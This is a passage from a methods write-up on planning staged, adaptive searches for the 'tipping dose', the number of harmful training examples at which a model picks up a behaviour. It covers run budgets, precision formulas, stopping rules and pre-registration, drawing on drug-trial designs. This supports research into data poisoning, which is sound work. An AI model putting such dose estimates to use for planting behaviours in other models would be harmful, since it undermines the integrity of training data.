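The large saving comes from doing few runs at doses far from the one where the behaviour changes. A grid of 32 doses from 10 to 10,000 examples, with three seeds at each dose, needs 96 runs. On average, only about 11 of them have an expected response between 5% and 95%. The other 85 or so are on the floor or ceiling of the curve, where a handful of runs would have been enough.

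A staged search of the same range can start with the two rounds described earlier, one of seven coarse doses and one of four finer ones, then add a third round of eight runs close to the estimated tipping dose, for a total of 19 runs. For a curve like Lelle's, 12 of these have an expected response between 5% and 95%, about as many as in the 96-run grid. The staged search should therefore locate the tipping dose about as precisely as the grid does, with a fifth of the runs.

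The saving depends mostly on how little the researcher knows at the start. The next table repeats the count for narrower ranges, with the same spacing and three seeds per dose in the grid.

| Highest dose ÷ lowest dose | Grid | Staged search | Runs saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96 | 19 | 80% |
| 100 | 66 | 17 | 74% |
| 10 | 36 | 15 | 58% |
| 3.2 | 21 | 14 | 33% |

Part of the difference comes from the grid's use of three seeds at each dose. A grid with one seed per dose needs 32 runs to cover the widest range, but only three or four of them fall in the transition, where runs are most informative. The staged search still uses 13 fewer runs than this and places about three times as many in the transition.

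A researcher in a hurry can merge the last two rounds by spreading 12 runs evenly across the bracket. Eight or nine of them would then have an expected response between 5% and 95%, compared with 12 in the three-round version, so the second round adds much more than the third, as in the noise-free search.

### How many runs a given precision needs

Another way to save runs is to ask for no more precision than the decision requires. If the runs are close to the tipping dose and the slope is known, the number needed is approximately

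*n* ≈ ( *s* / (slope × desired standard error) )²

where *s* is the standard deviation of a single run's measured response, and the slope is the rise in response per unit of dose.

An answer that is right to within 10% with 95% confidence needs a standard error of about 5%. At a tipping dose of 18 examples, that is 0.9 examples. With Lelle's slope of 0.076 per example and an average scatter of 0.14, the formula gives

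(0.14 / (0.076 × 0.9))² ≈ 4

The scatter near the tipping dose was closer to 0.19, which gives about eight runs, the safer number to plan for. Halving the allowed error quadruples the number of runs, so an answer to within 5% would take about 31 runs and one to within 20% only two. With as few as two runs, the formula underestimates the error because it assumes the slope and the scatter are known.

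Neither quantity is known before the search, but both can be guessed. The second round gives a rough slope, and a similar experiment may provide a value for the scatter. Otherwise, 20 percentage points is a reasonable guess for a behaviour that develops gradually in each run. Where runs split into two groups at 0% and 100%, the standard deviation at the midpoint is 50 points. For the same slope, this larger scatter raises the number of runs from eight to more than 50.

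Sometimes a bracket is precise enough. Suppose a team's data filter leaves no more than five harmful examples in a training set, and the first round puts the tipping dose between 10 and 32. The team doesn't need to know whether it is 14 or 25. It would be better to use the remaining runs to train on five harmful examples with several different seeds, to check how often a model picks up the behaviour at that dose.

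When higher doses take more compute, the number of runs is a poor measure of the compute used. Li and colleagues score each possible run by its expected gain divided by its compute to the power of 0.4. A run that takes ten times as much compute therefore needs only about 2.5 times the expected gain to score equally. Dividing by the full compute would favour runs that use less compute much more strongly, which may be better when many useful low doses remain untried.

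### When to stop

A recommended dose can stop changing while its estimate is still imprecise, as in the simulated 16-patient trial described earlier. Wheeler and colleagues describe a real trial that was set to end once there was more than a 90% chance that the next five patients would all get the same dose. It ended after 37 patients, with an estimated risk of 16% at the recommended dose and a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 44%.

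A researcher who wants to know the tipping dose should instead stop when the dose's confidence interval is narrow enough. Wheeler and colleagues include a rule of this kind in their list. With few runs, the rule can stop the experiment too early, because three or four results may agree by luck and make the interval too narrow. It helps to set a minimum number of runs for the last round, and to calculate the interval from the planned scatter whenever the observed scatter is smaller.

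Checking for significance after every batch raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose the true response at some dose is exactly 50%, and the researcher tests for a difference from 50% after each of five equal batches, stopping at the first *p*-value below 5%. The chance of a false alarm is then about 14%. Sequential tests correct for the repeated checks. *AdaStop* (2023) presents one that determines how many times to train a set of reinforcement-learning agents before ranking them. A researcher could use a similar test to find which of two recipes gives the higher response at a fixed dose.

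The plan also needs a rule for when to give up if the behaviour does not appear at any dose in the first round, such as after running a fixed number of extra seeds at the most promising dose.

### What to decide before the first run

A researcher who chooses doses as results come in can also bias the conclusion, often without meaning to. On the curve fitted to Lelle's data, a target level of 30% gives a tipping dose of about 16 examples, and a target of 70% gives about 20. Someone who picked the target after seeing the results could make the model look about a quarter more or less resistant. Stopping as soon as the estimate looks right, or dropping an odd run as a technical failure, can also bias the conclusion.

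The researcher should therefore write down these decisions before training starts:

- the target level, and whether the goal is the tipping dose or the half-of-runs dose
- the range of doses, the scale, and what stays fixed as the dose changes
- the list of seeds, in the order in which the runs will use them
- the rule that turns results into the next doses, and the curve for the final estimate
- the stopping rule and the maximum number of runs
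- the test for a falling curve, such as two extra seeds at any dose whose response is below the target level after a lower dose has passed it
- the grounds for excluding a run, which can include a crash but not a surprising response.

Reports of drug trials can omit such details. Yin and colleagues found 61 published trials that used the time-to-event version of the continual reassessment method, and only five reported enough for someone else to repeat the final analysis. All the results papers for trials that used the rolling six, a simpler rule-based design, reported enough. An adaptive search that follows a simple rule is easier to report fully, which is another reason to use up-and-down or staged designs when they perform about as well as model-based ones.

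A written rule helps only if people follow it or record why they did not. In the pancreatic cancer trial, two patients had to complete nine weeks of treatment before anyone received a higher dose. Yin and colleagues found that the fifth patient received a higher dose when only the first patient had completed the assessment period, and the trial's paper doesn't explain why. A training log should list the results available at each decision, what the rule recommended and what the researcher did.

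Simulations of the plan should cover a wide range of possible curves. For drug trials, Wheeler and colleagues recommend scenarios in which each dose in turn is the right one, and others in which the right dose lies outside the range. A training plan needs a few more, including a curve that rises and then falls, a transition much sharper than expected, and seeds that split into two groups.

### When a grid is better

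A grid is the better choice when the researcher's time to design an adaptive search costs more than the compute it would save. If each run takes a minute, there is little point in designing a search to avoid 77 of them.

Grids can also meet a tight deadline if there are enough machines. With ten machines, the 96-run grid takes ten rounds and the staged search takes three, so the staged search saves time as well as compute. The grid is faster only on a large cluster, where it takes two rounds with 48 machines and one with 96.

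When one experiment measures several behaviours, a single grid covers all their tipping doses. A staged search can share its seven first-round runs across behaviours, but it then needs 12 more for each behaviour with a separate transition. That makes 91 runs for seven behaviours and 103 for eight, so the grid needs fewer runs from about eight behaviours. If some transitions overlap, the staged search needs fewer runs than the grid up to a larger number of behaviours.

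Another reason to use a grid is that the shape of the curve may be unknown. The staged search assumes that the interesting part of the curve is where neighbouring coarse doses give different results. It could therefore miss a behaviour that appears only in a narrow band between two coarse doses, which a fine grid would probably detect.

Google's *Quasi-random search*, part of a guide to tuning neural networks, gives more reasons to fix all the runs in advance. The researcher can change the objective afterwards without retraining, which in a dose search would mean choosing a new target level or behaviour. The results also do not depend on how many runs were in parallel, and the experiment is easier to repeat months later. The guide recommends quasi-random points, which spread evenly over several settings without forming a regular grid, but allows a plain grid for one or two settings.

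Google also says that, in its experience, an adaptive method rarely beats a quasi-random search with twice its budget, especially when many runs are in parallel. Google is describing searches for the best combination of several settings, where one result reveals little about distant combinations. This does not contradict a fivefold saving on a single rising curve, where one clear result rules out every dose on one side of it. The warning applies more directly to searches over dose, learning rate and batch size together.

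### A complete protocol

This plan is for a behaviour whose tipping dose could be anywhere from 10 to 10,000 examples. The target level is 50%, and the plan aims to estimate the tipping dose to within about 10%. Every run has a new seed and about 300 test outputs.

| Round | Doses | Runs | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Zero, with two seeds; 10, 32, 100, 316, 1,000, 3,162 and 10,000, with one seed each | 9 | 9 |
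| 2 | Four doses inside the bracket, at equal ratios | 4 | 13 |
| 3 | Four doses from the estimated 25% point to the estimated 75% point, with two seeds each | 8 | 21 |
| Reserve | Depends on the results | 3 | 24 |

The first round finds the bracket, measures the floor and tests for a falling curve. A halving search would need only five runs, including the two at the ends, to find the same bracket, but it would take more rounds and leave several high doses untested. If the response drops below 50% at a dose above the bracket, the researcher uses two reserve runs to repeat that dose and treats the drop as real only if the three runs average below 50%.

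On Lelle's curve, the response would be about 1% at 10 examples and 99% at 32, so the second round would use 13, 16, 20 and 25 examples, where the expected responses are roughly 9%, 31%, 73% and 92%. These responses imply that the 25% and 75% points are near 15 and 21 examples, so the third round would train two models at each of 15, 17, 19 and 21 examples.

With Lelle's averages in place of new runs, a straight line through the third-round results and the two middle results of the second round crosses 50% at 17.8 examples, compared with 18.1 from all 30 of Lelle's runs. If single runs scatter by 19 points, the 95% interval for the ten-run estimate is about 16.2 to 19.5 examples, or 9% either way. Simulations of small drug trials suggest such intervals are somewhat too narrow.

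Three outcomes change the budget:

- **No response reaches 50% in the first round.** The researcher uses the three reserve runs at the dose with the highest response. If half of all runs at that dose would show the behaviour, the chance that all four miss it is 6%. If they do, the search ends after 12 runs and reports that it found no crossing in this range.
- **The second round jumps from floor to ceiling between neighbouring doses.** The transition is then sharper than expected, and the midpoint between those doses is already within about 12% of the tipping dose. The researcher spreads the eight runs of the third round across that gap.
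- **The curve really does fall.** It has a second tipping dose on the falling side, which needs its own second and third rounds. These add 12 runs, for a maximum of 36.
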